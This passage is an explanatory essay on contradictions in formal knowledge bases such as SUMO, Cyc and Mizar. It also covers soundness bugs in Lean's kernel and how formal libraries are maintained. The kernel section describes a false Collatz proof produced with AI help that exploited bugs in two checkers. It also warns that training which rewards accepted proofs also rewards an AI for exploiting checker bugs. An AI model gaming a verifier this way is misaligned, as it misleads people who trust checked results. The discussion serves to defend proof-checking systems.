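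This evidence covers HOL and everything that people define in it, but not SUMO, whose axioms describe governments, weather and much else. To show that SUMO is consistent, someone would have to build a model in which all its axioms are true, and programs that search for models can't handle a theory that large.

### Contradictions that provers have found

People can still look for contradictions. Most provers work by deriving one, so in principle a user can check a knowledge base by giving a prover the axioms without a theorem to prove. On a large base this rarely works, because nothing guides the prover's search toward axioms that conflict.

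In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (2017), Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues narrowed the search for contradictions to subsets of the axioms. Their program picks a symbol, such as the name of a relation, takes one or more axioms that contain it, and adds the axioms that seem to define those axioms' symbols. The prover E then has three seconds to derive a contradiction from the subset. The team ran 48,600 such tests on a first-order translation of SUMO with 55,588 formulas, for a total of at most about 40 hours of proving time.

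E found contradictions in 653 subsets, and 623 of these came from starting with the most frequent symbols. All of them involved one faulty axiom, which was supposed to define the union of two classes but used the relation "is an instance of" instead of "is a member of".

The axiom also has a more serious flaw. Under the axiom, U is the union of C₁ and C₂ exactly when a certain condition holds, and that condition holds trivially if C₁ isn't a set or class. If C₁ is a person, every object U equals the "union", so all objects are equal to one another, the same collapse as with the two heights. The flaw may have come from the translation into first-order logic rather than from SUMO itself.

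After the team removed the axiom, E found no more contradictions, but it ran out of time on about 85% of the subsets, so this was weak evidence that none remained. Later searches found more. Pease and Schulz report in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory* that they typically find a few each year as provers improve. For one search, they generated 45,387 subsets in a few hours, and the prover Vampire took over a day to work through them.

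That search produced a 120-step proof that combined facts about storms with facts about the United Nations. SUMO had a rule that anything located in an air stream is a gas. The prover put the United Nations in an air stream, but SUMO classes it as a collection, which can't be a gas. To find the cause, a program removed the axioms one at a time and tried to derive the contradiction again. The rule about air streams was essential, but the United Nations was not, since other collections gave the same result. A bird can be located in an air stream without being a gas, so the repair replaced "located in" with "part of".

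People used SUMO productively while it still contained contradictions like this. A prover that works with a small, relevant subset of the axioms usually doesn't encounter them. When it does, the derivation never uses the assumption that the theorem is false, which shows that the axioms are inconsistent and that the proof doesn't support the theorem. Users who inspect their proofs can therefore manage explosion, but it is more serious for a knowledge base that automatically stores each theorem and builds on it.

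Schulz and colleagues also tested the Mizar library and part of OpenCyc. They found two contradictions in OpenCyc, one of which came from confusing temporal objects with geographical regions. They found none in Mizar in 286,614 tests of ten seconds each. This fits the argument for definitions, since the Mizar library consists almost entirely of definitions and proved theorems.

Small theories can hide contradictions too. In a manuscript of 1970, Gödel tried to prove the existence of God from axioms about "positive" properties. He called a property φ an essence of x if having φ necessarily brings with it every property that x has:

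∀ψ (ψ(x) ⊃ □∀y (φ(y) ⊃ ψ(y)))

The prover Leo-II found in 2013 that his axioms and definitions are inconsistent. The argument is short:

1. Take a property that nothing can have, such as being different from itself. It brings every other property with it, because there are no exceptions, so it is an essence of everything.
2. Gödel defined necessary existence as having only essences that necessarily have instances. If anything had necessary existence, something would therefore have the impossible property. So nothing can have it.
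3. Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and they imply that every positive property could have an instance. This contradicts step 2.

Dana Scott's transcription of the manuscript avoids the problem by requiring that x itself have φ, so the impossible property is no longer an essence of anything. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo say Scott's addition was meant to be cosmetic. Philosophers had debated the argument for about forty years without noticing that the addition was essential. According to Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo's *The Inconsistency in Gödel’s Ontological Argument* (2016), the prover found the contradiction automatically, but people took a long time to understand and verify its proof. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) has since reproduced the result.

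*Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner and Zalta, 2017) reports that the paradox in Zalta's theory of abstract objects came to light while people were writing the theory in Isabelle/HOL. In this theory, an abstract object can "encode" properties that it doesn't have. For example, Sherlock Holmes encodes being a detective but isn't one. If K is the property of encoding some property that one doesn't have, and a is the abstract object that encodes only K, then a has K if and only if it doesn't.

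Zalta knew of this danger and had banned "encodes" from the formulas that define properties. But those formulas could still contain descriptions of the form "the y such that …", and "encodes" could appear inside a description. The repaired theory allows some property expressions to refer to nothing, much as free logic allows 1/0 to refer to nothing.

Failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that none exists, because provability is undecidable and the shortest proof may be far too long to find. A program can sometimes prove a small theory consistent by constructing a model, as Nitpick did for Scott's version of Gödel's argument. A consistent theory may still be useless. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies*, warn that a translation of SUMO or Cyc can be consistent without being faithful to the original.

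### Bugs in the kernel

Consistent axioms don't help if the kernel, the program that checks the proofs, has a bug. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel certify a proof of False, the statement that is never true, without contradictory assumptions.

Such bugs used to be very rare in Lean. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one against the kernel of Lean 3 in its entire history. But between July and September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight faults that could have let Lean accept a false theorem. AI systems helped find several of them. In its 22 July release notes, Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one.

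The best-known case began three days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

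The disproof was wrong. The forum thread *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, started by skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation at length. Lean's kernel generates helper types for certain complicated data types. Some arguments disappear in the process, and the kernel never checked them. Nanoda did check them, but an older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression Kumar's proof used there. Someone had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and Kumar can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a short proof of False based on the kernel bug. They now advise anyone who checks untrusted proofs to keep the external checker up to date as well.

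Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more faults, which are described in Lean's notes of 21 August. The table shows how other checkers handled these faults and the Collatz bug.

| Fault in Lean | Result with independent checkers |
|---|---|
| The kernel skipped some arguments of complicated data types (the Collatz case) | The current nanoda rejected the proof, but a week-old version accepted it; lean4lean had the same fault |
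| The kernel stored equality results in a way that made later answers depend on the order of the questions | Nanoda rejected both false proofs based on this |
| The kernel didn't reject an expression whose type it couldn't work out | Nanoda accepted the false proof; the developers believe that lean4lean wouldn't |
| A 32-bit counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory | Nanoda doesn't have this fault |

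Independent checkers help, but they aren't fully independent. Part of Lean4lean's design came from the main kernel, and a bug came with it. An attacker can also combine unrelated bugs in two checkers, as in the Collatz proof. Running more checkers makes this harder and takes little time. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page shows that one of them, written from scratch, rechecks all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes. At the same speed, a proof as long as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take three or four hours to check.

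According to Lean's September notes, all three of Selsam's faults require a deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to people who check only their own proofs. The risk would be greater for a universal knowledge base, because it would take most of its proofs from AI systems, and training that rewards a system for every proof the kernel accepts also rewards it for exploiting a bug.

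Some faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short false proof that exploits Lean's function for cutting up strings. According to Lean's September notes, the running program didn't match the function's logical definition. Jones's plan to accept results from fast evaluators carries the same risk, since each evaluator is another program that may not match the logic. SPaDE's signatures would at least show which theorems relied on a given evaluator.

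In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL construct data types such as lists from ordinary definitions, using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles data types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that part. Keeping data types out of the kernel is a real advantage of the simpler logic, although its types are less expressive.

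### Living with contradictions

A large base of facts will probably always contain some contradictions, so its designers need ways to limit their effects. Cyc does this with microtheories. Each assertion belongs to a context, which may inherit assertions from more general contexts, and assertions are expected to be consistent only within a context. Vampires exist in a microtheory for *Dracula* but not in one for everyday life. The two surveys of the mountain could go into separate microtheories, and anyone who asked for its height would have to choose a microtheory.

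This works well if most questions need only one context. If a question needs facts from two contexts that disagree, someone has to decide which facts to carry over, and the original problem returns. SPaDE's contexts have the same strength and limitation.

Belief revision is the study of which beliefs to give up when they conflict. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions for a rational change of belief, including giving up no more than necessary. In the mountain example, the reasoner could drop either height or the assumption that the mountain has only one height (perhaps one survey measured the rock and the other the snow on top). Logic alone doesn't determine which to drop, so the reasoner also needs to rank its beliefs by how well supported they are.

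The number of possible repairs grows quickly with the number of contradictions. If a base contains ten separate contradictions, each arising from seven axioms, there are 7¹⁰ or about 280 million ways to remove one axiom from each. *A Theory of Interactive Debugging of Knowledge Bases in Monotonic Logics* (2016) describes a program that works out the possible repairs, asks an expert whether some consequence of the axioms is true, and discards the repairs that don't fit the answer. In an example about a secretary named Pam, two answers are enough to identify the faulty formula.

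A formal knowledge base makes one part of belief revision easy. When someone withdraws an axiom, a program can find all the theorems that depend on it, because each proof shows which axioms it used. Those theorems may still be true, but they need new proofs.

In a paraconsistent logic, a knowledge base can contain a contradiction without implying every other statement. In Graham Priest's logic of paradox, for example, a statement can be true, false or both. Suppose A is both and Q is only false. Then "A or Q" and "not A" are true, but Q isn't. The rule used in line 6 of the derivation above is therefore invalid in this logic.

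People also use that rule to reason by elimination. If my keys are in my coat or on the table, and they aren't in my coat, they must be on the table. Priest's logic doesn't allow this inference unless we also assume that nothing about the keys is contradictory.

A paraconsistent logic also wouldn't stop the contradiction about the mountain's height from spreading. Lines 3 and 4 only replace equals with equals, which most paraconsistent logics permit. Multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by n then gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal and every mountain has every height. The knowledge base would have to weaken its rules for equality too, or go back to recording reports.

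The best option for a knowledge base in higher-order logic seems to be dividing it into contexts and recording which axioms each theorem depends on. This keeps classical logic, so existing provers still work, and it limits a contradiction to the contexts that contain it. A paraconsistent logic weakens reasoning throughout the base to guard against contradictions that affect only a small part of it. None of these remedies determines which source is right when two disagree.

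### Keeping a library usable

A library can be consistent and still become hard to maintain and use. Van Doorn and Ebner (2020) point out in *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* that logical coherence is only one of the properties people want from a library. Experts spend a lot of time maintaining large libraries, and outsiders often find them too hard to understand to contribute.

One cause is that the underlying software keeps changing. In August 2026, Lean changed how far it unfolds definitions when it compares types. The change made the system more predictable on large projects, but it could also stop a tactic from applying a lemma that it had applied before. A theorem whose proof breaks in this way is still true, but someone has to repair the proof. Renaming causes less trouble because the old name can keep working for a while, with a warning that gives the new one.

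*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mathlib's maintainers cope with this. They use such warnings in the library, redesign parts of it to compile faster, and have written tools to sort new contributions for review. They also rely on linters, programs that flag common problems, such as a theorem with an assumption that its proof never uses. Linters work for common-sense knowledge bases too, and SUMO's editor flags terms that have no documentation or no connection to the rest of the hierarchy.

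Linters are less help with definitions that overlap. The degree of a polynomial is its highest power of x, so x² + 1 has degree 2, but one convention gives the polynomial 0 degree 0 and another gives it −∞. Both definitions are consistent, but the rule that the degree of a product is the sum of the degrees holds only for the second. With the first, 0 · x has degree 0, while the separate degrees add up to 1. Mathlib has both versions under different names, with lemmas that connect them. If thousands of AI agents each defined whatever they needed, a knowledge base could end up with dozens of versions of the same concept and no such lemmas, and a theorem about one version would be of no use to someone working with another.

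People prevent this in Mathlib by reviewing contributions, including those AI systems write, before they enter the library. Review is now far slower than writing. At Mathlib's average growth rate, its reviewers would need about 51 years to add all the code Claude wrote on Fermat's Last Theorem.

Reviewers could save most of this time by letting the kernel check the proofs. But the proofs would still need repairs whenever Lean changed, and long, repetitive proofs have more places where a new version could break them. AI systems could probably do most of the repairs, since they can use the kernel to check whether a proof works again. They would have no such check when choosing which of several competing definitions the library should keep.
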